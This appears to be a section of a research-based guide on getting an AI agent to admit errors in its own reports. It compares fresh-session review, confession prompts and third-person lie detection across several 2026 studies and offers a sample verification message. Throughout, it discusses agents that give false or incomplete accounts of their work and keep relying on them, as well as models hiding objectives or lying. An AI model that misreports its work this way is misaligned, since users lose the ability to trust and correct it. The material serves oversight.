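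Starting a fresh conversation removes the agent's earlier assurances from the input, though it adds no facts. The role-relabelling experiments give some reason to expect this to help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested it on 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The score was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

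| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| In a fresh session, without the earlier conversation | 28.6% |
| Once, in the same session | 27.1% |
| By a subagent that received the context | 23.8% |
| Twice, in the same session | 21.7% |

The fresh review clearly beat the repeated one. Its lead over a single review in the same session was small enough to be due to chance, and its lead over the subagent narrowly missed statistical significance. An earlier version of the paper reported clearer advantages over both, but those came from the first of three runs. The result supports using a new session for a second review, but it doesn't support skipping the first one. All four scores are low, and planted errors may differ from the errors a model makes itself.

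*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested a second round of fresh review, with and without questions passed between the reviewer and the author, and found that one round worked best.

When a fresh reviewer finds an error, the original agent still hasn't admitted it and may keep relying on its false report. The user can give that agent the specific finding, since stating the right answer worked far better than asking again in Tran's experiment.

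### Wording a user can apply

The shop could send its agent this message about the discount:

> You reported that orders of $100 or more get the discount. List the evidence for and against that claim, citing the code and any test output. Run an order of exactly $100 and include the result. Then tell me whether the claim is right, wrong, or impossible to judge from this evidence. Also list anything relevant that you did not check.

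No one seems to have tested this message as a whole. The evidence for its parts varies:

| Advice | Status |
|---|---|
| Avoid presupposing a fault | Tested on chat answers, with different effects across models |
| Allow "I cannot tell" | Tested, but some models overuse it |
| Name the specific claim | Partly tested, with one clear benefit for right answers |
| Offer full statements instead of "yes" or "no" | Informal observation, with some related tests |
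| Ask for evidence for and against | Inferred |
| Ask what the agent did not check | Inferred |

The advice against presupposing a fault has the most support. The experiments with review prompts showed that a request that presupposes errors can lower a model's accuracy or lead it to invent errors. Even saying that there might be an error may do harm. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell by 11.2 points after Kumar and colleagues told it this, but they did not compare the result with a neutral request, so the wording may not be the whole cause.

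A question can also supply the content of a false confession. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no implanted bad behaviour that still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details that came largely from the question.

Some models confess more readily than others to traits they weren't trained to have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to each of four such traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these confessions may have been accurate, because one of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do.

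Prompts that allow the answer "I cannot tell" make a model much more likely to decline to judge when it should. In a small test with 40 cases per condition, *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) found that a model correctly declined in 75% to 85% of cases when the prompt invited it to. In an earlier result without the invitation, the rate was near zero. However, a model may also use this option when it knows the answer, as Tran's often did. Asking the model to say what evidence is missing when it answers "I cannot tell" might make that reply more useful, but this is also an inference.

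In one experiment, Mistral-7B kept far more of its right answers when the user repeated its answer in the question than when the user asked "Are you sure?" Naming the claim this way also makes clear to the agent which statement the user means, but the experiment does not show that it makes a model admit more real errors.

When questioning models about hidden objectives, Li and colleagues informally observed that offering full statements as options often worked better than offering "yes" or "no". This fits the finding that lettered options usually reduced models' lean toward "No". Li and colleagues also got more details by asking a multiple-choice question before open ones, because the model built on its honest first reply. The same method could make an agent build on a false first reply.

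Asking about "the agent" instead of "you" may help when the user pastes a transcript into a new conversation. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked about an AI in a transcript than when asked "Did you lie?" In the basic versions of the prompts, though, the third-person one also let the model explain its reasoning and give a score, while the direct question required a single letter.

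Asking a model about AI assistants in general is less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), this approach removed most of models' tendency to understate their harmful behaviour, but the answers still gave little information about how the particular model would behave.

The message asks for evidence on both sides because of the finding that models respond better to a challenge when they redo the work. The agent could still reply with two lists of plausible reasons, so the message also asks for code and test output that the shop can check. It asks the agent to list what it did not check because many reports in the file reviews did not mention the unread files. The confession question in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also covers omitted facts as well as inaccurate statements. An agent can answer such a question only if it knows what it skipped,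 so the shop should compare the reply with the log.
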